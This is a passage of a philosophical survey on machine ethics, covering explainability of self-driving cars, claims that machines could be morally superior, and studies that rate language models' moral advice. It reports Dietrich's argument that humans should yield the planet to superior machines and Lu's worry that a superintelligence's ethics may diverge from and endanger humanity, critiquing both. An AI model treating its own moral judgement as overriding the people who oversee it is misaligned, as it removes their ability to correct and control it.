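Premise 3 is too strong. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes as another way to get the benefits people hoped explanations would bring. If a car tends to pass cyclists too closely when the sun is low, accident and near-miss records can reveal the pattern. Engineers can then retrain the network and test whether the pattern is gone, without learning how the network weighs its inputs.

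But judging a machine by its outcomes can mean discovering a fault only after people have died. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system for adjusting the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. An engineer could have found this weakness beforehand by studying the design.

That engineer would have found a cause, however, not a normative reason. If we explained the event by reasons, we would say that the system lowered the nose because it registered the nose as too high, which sounds sensible but leaves out the fault. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that the methods researchers use to explain black boxes (systems whose workings people cannot follow) also give causal explanations. Describing these as reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

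People need normative reasons when every part of a machine works as designed but the design gives someone's interests too little weight. Testing a car's sensors will not reveal that its design puts too much weight on saving a passenger a minute compared with protecting a cyclist. A critic needs to know the weighting and the reasons for it to find this flaw. *Justifiability and AI* therefore defends justifiability as a goal distinct from explainability.

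The argument from correcting mistakes therefore supports access to a decision's causes more often than it supports demanding a justification. It does not settle how much accuracy to give up for that access, and medical ethicists have not settled this either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 publications spanning six years and finds no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, nor any trend towards one.

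### Choices made in advance

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues imagine a driver whose brakes suddenly fail and who has to choose between hitting a group of pedestrians and crashing into a wall. Real drivers in such an emergency do what they can, and most are left unsure whether they did the right thing. The philosopher Patrick Lin has drawn attention to how a programmed response differs. The argument can be put like this:

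1. A driver who harms someone through a split-second choice has an excuse, because there was no time to think.
2. The makers of a self-driving car choose its responses in advance, with plenty of time to think.
3. Anyone who deliberately chooses something that may harm others must be able to justify it.
4. So the makers must be able to justify the car's responses.

Premise 2 fits a car that follows a written rule, such as swerving towards the emptier lane, but it poorly describes a car that has learned to drive from data. Engineers choose the recordings that car learns from, the measure of success and the tests it has to pass. Nobody decides that it will pull out behind a particular cyclist on a particular bend, and the manoeuvre may surprise its engineers.

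A defender of the argument can answer that the makers still deliberately released a car whose responses they could not fully predict. The makers then still have a duty to justify, but it now applies to releasing the car, and they might be able to meet it with test results alone.

### Whether machines face a double standard

The demand for reasons may also set an unfair standard for machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge who refuses bail may give a few sentences about the factors that mattered most. Judges are not usually expected to explain how their brains weighed those factors, and the stated reasons may rationalise a hunch. Judges also have wide discretion in deciding which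 witnesses to believe, and appeal courts are reluctant to interfere.

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes. Zerilli and colleagues would ask both people and machines for the kind of practical reasons people normally give each other, such as which factors counted and how much. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

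Their diagnosis has some psychological support. Young (2022) reports on researchers who think opaque algorithms bother people more than opaque judges or doctors do because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the contributors disagree about what trust in a machine requires. Erica Neely, a philosopher, remarks that "we trust other humans who are not transparent" and who are not perfectly consistent either. People trust them because of what they do most of the time, and Neely suspects that designers of moral machines should aim for the same. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson set a higher standard. They want a machine to act on a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree, so that the public can examine both the principle and the cases. They also insist on removing every contradiction during learning, which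 Neely doubts is always possible.

The roboticist Alan Winfield agrees that transparency is important but does not think it is enough. An elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot "why did you just do that?" and get a plain answer. If the robot reasons about ethics, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. The answers would help her predict its behaviour, and she might come to trust it if it then did what she expected. Winfield doubts that this trust would depend much on how ethical the robot was, and points out that nobody will know whether moral machines increase public trust without proper field trials.

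Neely's comparison works only if a machine's record is as good a guide as a person's. Hill gives a reason to doubt this in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. For the sake of argument, Hill accepts Zerilli and colleagues' assumption that opaque machines are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone, and are fairly predictable even where they are bad. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on different data for different goals. They may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, and some theorists fear they may even endanger humanity. Hill argues that if there were people whose minds varied that much, nobody should hand important decisions to them either, so asking more of machines is not a double standard.

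Two other papers add reasons why people may be easier to understand than machines. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that observers can often use familiar social norms to make sense of a person's decision, even when that person gives no reason. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the claim that people and machines are equally opaque, on the grounds that the reasons people give can also regulate what they do. A driver who tells a friend that she always gives cyclists plenty of room has some motive to do so the next day. When a language model explains a self-driving car's manoeuvre, the explanation has no such effect on the separate network that steers the car.

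Other philosophers defend a double standard. They argue that engineers can inspect and redesign a machine in ways that nobody can with a brain, so people bear more responsibility for how machines decide. They see a default reason to provide extra transparency where it has few drawbacks. They also doubt that every machine decides for practical reasons that could be reported. A network might recognise dogs in pictures by an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no thought a person could put into words. A translation into plain language might be unfaithful, and there would be no way to check it.

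Hill's argument is the most useful of these because it also suggests when to stop asking for more. As evidence builds up and people learn what kinds of mistakes a system makes, the difference between trusting the system and trusting a stranger shrinks. New software can widen this difference again, because the old record covers a system that is no longer on the road.

### Two hypothetical fleets

Suppose a regulator can license only one of two self-driving fleets, and the licensed fleet will drive ten billion miles a year. Fleet A can give faithful, checkable justifications for its choices but causes 8 deaths per billion miles, while Fleet B can't give such justifications but causes 5. These figures are invented. Choosing A would mean 30 more deaths a year, so someone who judges by outcomes, as Taylor recommends, would choose B.

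The regulator first has to establish that the gap is real. If each fleet has driven only a billion miles, 8 deaths against 5 could easily be chance. Assuming the deaths are independent, each fleet must drive about six billion miles before the expected difference reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Until then, A's justifications may be some of the best evidence the regulator has.

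Once the gap is established, the argument from imposed risk fails, unless the gap hides a transfer of risk. The argument rests on a person's interest in not being harmed, which fleet B serves better. Someone who bears the risk from 10,000 car miles a year has a 1 in 12,500 chance of dying that year with fleet A, and 1 in 20,000 with B. But suppose that 2 of A's 8 deaths are cyclists, and 4 of B's 5 are. B would then save passengers but kill twice as many cyclists, who would be right to demand a justification for that division despite the lower total. Discovering the division would take only accident records, not the car's reasons.

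Public reason requires the regulator to justify its choice to everyone. If B is safer for each group of road users, the regulator has a justification that people with very different moral views can accept. Wright's proposal would not favour A either, as long as both fleets keep to the law. But citizens might share a commitment that nobody may die because of a decision that no one can account for. Brändle and Schmidt allow that a shared absolute duty could rule out self-driving cars altogether, and such a duty would rule out B however much safer it was. But their method leaves every commitment open to revision. If B caused only 1 death per billion miles, keeping the commitment would lead to 70 more deaths a year, and it is hard to believe that most people would keep it.

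The argument from correcting mistakes depends on how fast each fleet improves. Suppose access to reasons lets engineers cut A's death rate by 15% a year, while B's engineers, who have only accident records, manage 5%. If both fleets drove the same distance every year, A would become the safer fleet in the sixth year. By the end of the twelfth year, it would also have caused fewer deaths in total. On these assumptions, a regulator willing to accept more deaths in the early years has a case for choosing A.

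The case for A depends on how much safer B is at the start. At these rates of improvement, if B starts with a third of A's death rate or less, A never makes up for its early deaths. If B's engineers can improve it as fast as A's, the argument fails however small B's initial advantage is. It also fails if A can improve in simulation or on test tracks, because the regulator could then license B now and switch to A once A is safer.

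The argument from advance choice applies to both makers, since both had time to think. B's maker has to justify releasing a car whose manoeuvres nobody can explain, and can point to the lives it saves. A's maker has to justify releasing a car that kills more people when a safer one is available. The regulator also decides in advance. If it chooses A, it accepts 30 extra deaths a year and cannot plead that it had to act in a split second. So the argument gives A no advantage once B is known to be safer, but it does imply that a company is wrong to release B without having measured the difference in deaths.

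## What it would mean for a machine to be morally superior

People who say that machines could be morally better than humans may mean that the machines would cause less harm, follow accepted rules more reliably, judge hard cases better, or see moral truths that people have missed. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A regulator who licenses a fleet of autonomous cars because it kills fewer people has found it superior only by the first standard. The death rate does not show whether the cars obey the traffic code, or how they would treat a cyclist whose interests conflict with the passenger's.

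### Harm, rules, judgement and insight

A machine causes less harm than people if fewer people get hurt when it does the job. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson expects driverless cars to cause less harm because human drivers are often distracted, tired or impaired. One measure would be deaths and injuries per billion miles on the same kinds of road. A machine needs no ethical reasoning to do well on this measure. In one of Alan Winfield's experiments, a guard robot tried to stop other robots from falling into a hole and could not save them all. Formosa and Ryan cite critics who observed that a more capable robot would have solved this problem, but a more ethical one would not.

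War is the usual example for rule-keeping. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots could behave better than soldiers, since they would not rape or pillage. Nobody in this debate disputes the old rules against both. A robot that kept them would show moral compliance, which means applying moral rules that others have already settled, without making new moral judgments. One could compare robots and soldiers in similar conditions by counting violations per thousand occasions on which a rule applies.

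The count of violations should include those that result from tampering. Winfield and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. Indurkhya thinks that hacking is no reason to deny machines a moral role, because people can also be bribed or blackmailed. But unlike a bribe to one soldier, the same altered line could affect every robot that runs the software.

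Hard cases arise when accepted duties conflict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely, in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the answer depends largely on what the robot is for. A robot that only fetches things should bring the wine. A care robot should probably refuse, if the person has agreed to let it look after their health. But if the person is dying and the aim is comfort, the harm to their health hardly matters. One could test a machine's judgement by giving it and some experienced carers the same unfamiliar cases, then comparing their answers with those a panel of ethicists reaches after long discussion.

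Moral insight means recognising something about right and wrong that nearly everyone else has missed, as early opponents of slavery did. The only obvious way to test a machine for it is to record the machine's unpopular moral claims and count how many of them later generations accept after hearing the reasons. This test is slow, and later generations might be mistaken too.

Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others. A fleet of cars could halve cyclist injuries by reacting quickly while speeding on every trip. A care robot could perfectly follow rules to respect a patient's wishes and protect the patient's health for years without anyone learning what it would do when the rules conflict, such as when the patient asks for more wine. In 1750, a machine might have agreed with a panel of respected moralists on every hard case, including disputes between slave owners,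 without ever evaluating whether slavery was permissible. Moral insight does not guarantee good conduct either, since a machine could correctly judge that slavery is wrong and still drive dangerously around cyclists.

Susan Anderson's view of driverless cars implies that a machine could cause less harm than people do without judging hard cases at all. The Andersons long held that machines should not act autonomously where lives are at stake, because people disagree about such decisions. Susan Anderson now makes an exception for cars. She argues that everyone agrees on causing the least harm, and that the cars would cause less than human drivers do. In her view, the public would decide what the cars should do in fatal dilemmas, probably by majority within each society.

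### The argument from evolved bias

The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that machines could be morally better than people because they have no evolutionary past. As Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, later restated it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Being moral means treating others as mattering, just as one matters oneself. People still do horrible things to each other and to animals, so they are required to get better at it.
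2. Evolution gave people strong preferences for their kin, for their own group and for mating, and these lead to child abuse, racism and rape.
3. The preferences are innate, so education cannot remove them, and people are unlikely to become much more moral than they are.
4. Engineers could build machines that have human-level intelligence and sympathy but lack these preferences.
5. Such machines would be morally superior to people, so people have a duty to build them.

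Dietrich calls the step from "I matter" to "others matter too" the Copernican turn, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. Humans have not completed this turn in 200,000 years, but Dietrich thinks the machines would do so instantly and would know that slavery is wrong as soon as they considered it. Dietrich concludes that humans should then let themselves go extinct and leave the planet to the morally superior machines.

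Some of the biology is doubtful. Dietrich relies on group selection, which many biologists dispute, and explains rape as an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations, which is at least as controversial. The argument could work without these claims, because few people would deny that humans favour themselves and their own. The supposed limit on human improvement is a bigger problem, because people have improved morally without a change in their genes. Dietrich points out that slavery was respectable in whole societies 150 years ago and is now illegal in every country, although it is still widespread.

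A machine can be biased even though it did not evolve. Dietrich expects engineers to reach human-level intelligence by working out the algorithms of the human mind, which presumably include the biased ones. A machine can also acquire human prejudices by learning from records of human behaviour, a problem Indurkhya notes in statistical methods generally. Amazon's recruitment tool marked women down even though it had no group of its own to favour.

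Dietrich's account of sympathy is also circular. Dietrich says intelligence is not enough for morality, because there are plenty of intelligent evil people. The machine also needs sympathy, which it is supposed to get by making the Copernican turn. But Dietrich has already said that making the turn takes sympathy, so an intelligent machine that starts without sympathy could not get it this way.

Even if the rest of Dietrich's argument is true, it does not follow that humans should go extinct. Anyone who has made the Copernican turn believes that others matter, and those others include humans. Dietrich infers from this that the machines would not kill people, but the same reasoning implies that people should not bring about their own extinction.

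In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons agree with Dietrich that people evolved to favour themselves and their group, but they do not share his call for human extinction. They argue that machines without this bias could learn to be more ethical, and that robots that behaved better than most humans could improve people by serving as role models. The Andersons think this would be better than leaving people to acquire moral understanding slowly through practice, because their mistakes harm others. They also expect the design work to reduce bias, because people who ask how machines should treat them are not trying to protect a position of their own. The Andersons compare this to Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society.

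The Andersons combine this hope with a demand for justification. They want machines to learn a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The principle would have to be open to public examination and cover every action, however trivial. In work with colleagues, Michael Anderson doubts that anyone will ever be able to guarantee that black-box systems trained on unvetted data will behave ethically.

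This method limits how superior the machine can be. The machine might apply the ethicists' principles more consistently than they do, but it would share any mistake that they all make. It could therefore follow rules more reliably than most people, and perhaps judge hard cases better, without any moral insight that ethicists lack. The Andersons report finding a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before, but it was implicit in the experts' own judgements.

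Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the reply, thinks people mostly know the moral norms and break them because they are tempted to favour themselves, their relatives or their group. A machine without these temptations would have what Kant called a "holy will", which follows the moral law without inner struggle. Such a machine would keep moral rules better than people do, even if it knew no more about morality than they do.

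None of these writers says enough about favouritism that is morally right. A father who gave his own daughter no more attention than a stranger's child would be a poor role model, and a patient may reasonably expect a care robot to put her first. Designers who want to remove bias have to decide which kinds of favouritism count as bias, and they cannot use evolutionary biology to settle that question.

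### Whether there is a standard to beat

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine can be better at morality only if there are moral truths to measure it against and people can know them. Philosophers dispute both conditions. Without known truths, a machine's consistency is no advantage, since it may be consistently wrong. Their example is a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. In chess, the result of the game shows whether a strategy worked, but nothing comparable shows whether the car was right. They add that if a machine did discover new moral truths, people would have to take its superiority on faith.

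Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on much of morality. Every plausible moral theory condemns killing for fun, and there is broad consensus on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. Rosas makes a similar point about human rights, and thinks that searching for absolute moral truths is more likely to lead to intolerance than agreement. Neely observes that people have to act before ethicists have settled everything, and sees no reason to demand more of machines. Adam Poulsen concedes more to the critics. Until people know the moral truths, Poulsen would let machines make ethical decisions only within fixed limits, with safety as the first priority. Within those limits, the machines would adapt their behaviour to each user's values.

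The force of the objection depends on the kind of superiority. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree that fewer deaths are better, other things being equal, and can count violations of a rule they all accept. In hard cases they agree only partly. The objection is most serious for moral insight, because moral truths must exist for a machine to find ones that people have missed.

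Formosa and Ryan also argue that a machine could do better in a hard case even if there are no objective moral truths. A driver suddenly has to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the driver, and hitting a child. A person would act on instinct, whereas a car might have time to weigh moral considerations. Formosa and Ryan think it is morally better to weigh them before a life-and-death decision, and conclude that the car could act better than a human. But they show only that the car could decide in a better way. If its makers gave the considerations indefensible weights, it might still make a worse choice than a driver who swerved on instinct.

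Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that human morality depends on more than ethical theory, because emotion, circumstances and evolutionary history all influence moral judgement. If emotion is necessary for moral judgement, a machine without emotions cannot judge well. Formosa and Ryan answer that emotions may be excellent shortcuts and motives for humans but can also mislead them. A machine might not need them, or engineers might program something that functions like guilt without being felt. This reply is plausible if emotions serve to direct attention to someone in pain, but less so if people have to feel suffering to understand why it matters. Dietrich is closer to the critics and thinks a moral machine would need to feel sympathy.

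Two contributors to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues partly side with the critics. Fabio Fossa thinks the critics' objections succeed against anyone who regards machines as moral agents of the same kind as humans, but mostly fail against machines that are merely tools operating within moral limits that people set. Winfield, writing in 2019 about simple laboratory robots, says none of them was better than humans at moral reasoning, and is not persuaded that even a machine with consciousness and free will would be.

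### Moral deskilling

Even if machines made better moral judgments than people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins think there would be a reason not to hand moral decisions over to them, because people might lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. Aristotle held that people gain moral understanding through practice and need it to live well. If he was right, people who left moral decisions to machines would lose some of that understanding even if every decision improved.

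Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen says nobody has shown to be true. Neely points out that people who own calculators still do some arithmetic themselves. The calculator is an awkward example, since many people who own one can no longer do long division. Poulsen argues more convincingly that people will still need moral reasoning to deal with each other.

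Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, and accept that losing moral skills would be worse than losing the skill of weaving by hand. They think the danger depends on how much moral work people hand over, and what kind. One machine in a laboratory poses no risk, but robots that took over much of the care of children and the elderly might. Even so, they say it would be "morally perverse" to refuse better decision makers just so people could keep making worse choices. People could still practise moral skills in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and through novels and video games. They could also use machines as advisers and make the final decision themselves, and they would probably still want to choose how to vote.

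Formosa and Ryan are surely right about driving. A driver learns little about morality from a split-second swerve, and a cyclist should not have to be injured for the sake of the driver's moral education. The deskilling objection is stronger in care work, because carers practise noticing what another person needs every day. Deskilling would also weaken people's control over the machines, because someone who has never had to weigh a patient's wishes against the patient's health will find it harder to notice when a robot weighs them badly.

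The Andersons predict the opposite, that people will improve by spending time with well-behaved robots. Neither prediction is based on studies of people who live with such machines. A robot that gave its reasons would probably teach better, since people could learn to judge new cases instead of copying what it did before.

### Whether a machine can make moral progress

Indurkhya doubts that a machine trained on past judgements could ever improve on them, and gives the example of a land dispute in Australia. Under the legal concept of *terra nullius*, settlers could claim land that nobody occupied, and until 1992 Australian courts treated the whole country as unoccupied before the settlers came. In *Mabo v Queensland (No. 2)*, the High Court held that the earlier decisions were legally flawed, because Aboriginal people were already living there. Indurkhya argues that an algorithm based on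 past judgements could not have departed from them in this way.

Indurkhya compares such changes to the scientific revolutions that the historian Thomas Kuhn described, in which scientists replace the framework they work in. A program that has learned from 50 years of British singles charts might predict the next hit, but not a drastic change of taste such as atonal music. Similarly, Indurkhya says, a machine that learns from past data could not discover that slavery is immoral.

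This is convincing for a machine that only predicts what usually comes next. A program trained on Australian land cases up to 1991 would probably have predicted that Mabo would lose. But the judges had learned the law from past cases too. They also knew that people had been living on the land, and that ignoring those people's rights conflicted with equality before the law. A program designed to look for contradictions might have found this one. The Andersons expect their method to expose inconsistencies in ethicists' judgements.

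But finding a contradiction does not show which belief to give up. The court could have made the law more consistent by weakening its commitment to equality. Defenders of slavery often resolved a similar conflict by denying that the people they enslaved were fully human. Moral progress requires giving up the right belief, and a record of past judgements may not show which one that is.

Machines can improve on past human decisions when they have some other measure of success. The Go program AlphaGo first learned with human guidance, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professional players now study the strategies they found. But ethics has no measure comparable to winning a game, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out with the car on the cliff. This supports a weaker version of Indurkhya's objection, that a machine would need something besides past human verdicts to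 guide it.

People can make moral progress even though they learn from the past. Opponents of slavery grew up in societies that accepted it, and some changed their minds after hearing what enslaved people had suffered. A machine can also be given such testimony, although it may not respond as they did. A present-day language model's condemnation of slavery doesn't show whether a machine can make moral progress, because the model was trained on what people wrote after abolition. A better test would be to train a model only on texts from before the anti-slavery movement, give it accounts by enslaved people, and see whether it condemns slavery.

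### Machines that surpass people and diverge from them

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three conditions for an AI system to have its own ethics instead of one that engineers gave it. The system must be able to work out for itself which moral principles it should follow, form intentions based on those principles, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu denies that current language models meet these conditions, partly because they produce moral statements by predicting the next word. That reason is hard to reconcile with Lu's own approach, which is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it.

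Lu then turns to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at the full range of cognitive tasks. Lu counts moral reasoning among these tasks, so such an AI would be morally superior largely by definition. Lu suggests that it might achieve this superiority partly by correcting for framing effects, the tendency to judge the same choice differently when it is worded differently. It could also make all its decisions serve one set of goals, so that no competing desire would override its moral intentions. It could keep a complete log of its moral decisions and search it for inconsistencies, or develop moral concepts that people lack.

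These abilities support different claims about moral superiority. Correcting for framing effects should improve the AI's judgement of hard cases. Unified goals would make it follow its principles more reliably, including any bad ones. New moral concepts might bring insight, but people have invented many moral concepts that they were later right to abandon.

Lu expects the ethics of such an AI to diverge from human ethics, perhaps until most people can no longer understand it. For example, the AI might endorse a scheme for redistributing wealth that many people reject. Moral relativists, who hold that whether a moral judgement is true depends on a person's culture or outlook, could say that the AI has a different culture. Lu replies that people excuse moral differences between cultures because they can imagine having grown up in another culture, but nobody can imagine themselves in a superintelligence's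 place. If there are objective moral facts, the AI is more likely than people to find them, so it is hard to insist that it agree with them. Yet Lu warns that trusting the AI could endanger humanity, since its goals might have nothing to do with human interests.

A morally superior machine would not necessarily disagree with people. Lu allows that less advanced AI systems might come to agree with people by testing their judgements against reasons and counterexamples, but does not explain why a better reasoner would have to stop agreeing. A moral conclusion that people cannot understand could result from great insight or from a fault in the machine.

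Dietrich thinks that morally superior machines would not kill people, while Lu fears that they might threaten human existence. They differ because they judge moral superiority by different standards. Dietrich measures morality by concern for others, so a machine that disregarded people would not be superior. Lu's three conditions are about abilities and do not require the machine to care about anyone. A machine could meet all of them, and be better than everyone at deriving and revising principles, but still conclude that people do not matter.

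## How anyone could tell that a machine judges better

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, people can trust her percentages, and they can compare her with a rival who forecast the same days. Contested moral judgements can't be checked this way. When a care robot refuses to bring a patient a fourth glass of wine, blood tests may later show that the refusal protected the patient's health, but no test will show whether that mattered more than the patient's wish for a drink.

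Some parts of a moral judgement can be checked against what happens. The robot might predict how likely the patient is to fall after another glass, and a hospital could compare such predictions with how often patients actually fell. But a robot that predicted falls well might still give the patient's wishes the wrong weight. Researchers have had no outcomes to check that weighing against, so they have tested instead whether people can tell the machine from a person, whether people prefer its answers, whether it chooses as they would, and whether its reasoning satisfies experts.

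### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a computer's intelligence by whether a questioner could tell its written answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to morality in 2000. In their moral Turing test, a judge discusses moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Talking well about morality is different from behaving well, so in another version the judge instead reads descriptions of what the person and the machine did.

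A machine that passes the test resembles the people it is compared with, including in their faults. If most people would keep quiet about a colleague's petty theft, a machine that keeps quiet seems human. A machine that was always honest might fail, because the judge would notice that it was more honest than people are.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw this problem and suggested a comparative test, in which a judge says whether a person or a machine is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. This test allows for a machine that is morally better than the person, but its results are only as reliable as the judge's moral views. A judge who approved of slavery would mark down a machine that condemned it.

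### What people's ratings show

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified versions of both tests on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and kept the best answers. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each. They then showed the answers in pairs to 286 American adults without mentioning a computer. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of them.

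GPT-4 passed the comparative test because participants rated its answers higher on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Their preference was consistent but modest. When asked which answer they agreed with more, they chose GPT-4's on average about two more times in ten than the student's. GPT-4 failed the original test because, once the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified it more than half the time.

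Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed better. But about 70% of participants also mentioned word choice, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer than the students'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style.

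The choice of acts limits what the result can show even more than style does. The student and GPT-4 both called the armed robbery wrong, as almost anyone would. On questions like that, participants were comparing two explanations of the same verdict, so we learn little about who would judge a hard case better.

In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder cases. They compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. According to Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues concluded that language models had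 in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged readers to be skeptical of such findings because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns in that earlier study date from the period covered by GPT-4o's training data. To avoid this, they tested the older GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after that model's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style. Besides 100 people from an online panel and 69 business students, they invited some more experienced judges: 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, but those who had to choose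 between them picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them did this task, so their preference could easily be chance.

This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, because the style was similar and some of the judges knew the subject. It supports the claim that a model from 2023 could write advice that people found as useful as a well-known philosopher's, but it does not show whether the advice was right. People can often recognise a good moral argument they would not have thought of, just as they can follow a proof they could not have found, so high ratings are some evidence of good judgement. But they are no evidence where the raters share a blind spot. If 900 readers all overlook the interests of people not yet born, they will not mark down advice that does the same, and adding more readers with the same blind spot will not help.

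### Comparing choices with people's choices

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and compared their choices with those people had made in earlier experiments. In 14 of the cases, the patients differed in age, in how much they drank or in how many family members depended on them. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly chose as the majority of people had, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. When only the number of dependants differed, they often chose differently from the majority, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured patients with fewer dependants.

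The models also combined considerations differently from people. In another set of 28 comparisons, people generally gave age priority over drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

Different people's choices varied much more than one model's repeated answers. Across the 14 cases, 17% of people's choices went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6% of a model's choices, depending on the model. When the researchers let them flip a coin instead, people did so across the whole range of cases and the models hardly ever did. Training the models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people helped only partly. The most improved model predicted 77% of those people's other decisions, up from 58%. Trained models also began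 to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

These results show where models differ from people, but those differences are not necessarily mistakes. Favouring patients with dependants is popular, but a childless patient could reasonably call it unfair. A hospital might also prefer a model's uniform answers, because patients with equal claims should be treated the same whoever is on duty. The models' lack of indecision is more worrying. A good adviser points out close cases so that people know when to think harder, but a model that answers every case with the same confidence does not.

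Self-driving cars raise the same problem of interpretation. In dilemmas where a car has to kill one of two groups, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that most models in the GPT-4o family favoured law-abiding people about twice as strongly as human respondents did, and the young less than half as strongly. Anyone who thinks a car should ignore age would count the weaker preference for the young as an improvement. Changes between versions of a model are just as hard to assess. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Utilitarians and many followers of Kant would disagree about whether that made the advice better or worse.

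Consistency is easier to check because the checker doesn't need to know the right answer. If a model recommends an act under one wording of a question and advises against it under an equivalent wording, at least one answer is wrong. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a PsyPost article, describes four experiments of this kind by Maximilian Maier and colleagues. The first compared four models with 285 people. The researchers concluded that the models' biases in moral decisions were stronger than people's. Lu expects a superintelligence to correct for the effects of wording, but a model can evidently write persuasive moral advice without doing so.

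### Grading the reasoning

A teacher can mark an essay on a contested question without deciding which side is correct. *MoReBench* (2025) applies this idea to language models, using 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, the model has to act, for example when it is running a research project and could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

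Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for something seriously harmful to +3 for something essential. A model gets full marks if its written reasoning meets every positive criterion and no negative one. Another language model marks the reasoning, and its marks agree fairly well with human experts' marks.

The models did best at avoiding illegal or harmful recommendations, meeting 81% of those criteria on average. They met only 48% of the criteria for weighing conflicting considerations, on which a Qwen3 model did best, at 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 27%. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning did not predict a model's score on *MoReBench*. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria.

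Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases to test whether the marking favoured one side of a dilemma. The two groups of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within what chance would produce. The marking is therefore fair, but a high score cannot show that a verdict is right, because an equally good argument for the opposite verdict would score just as high.

A low score is more informative than a high one. In a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash left the patients out of its written reasoning. This is a reason to distrust its conclusion, whatever it was, if that reasoning actually produced the conclusion.

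The models in all these studies date from 2023 to 2025. Newer models are far better at mathematics and coding, but those skills did not predict *MoReBench* scores, so nobody can infer from them how well these models reason about morality.

### When deference is rational

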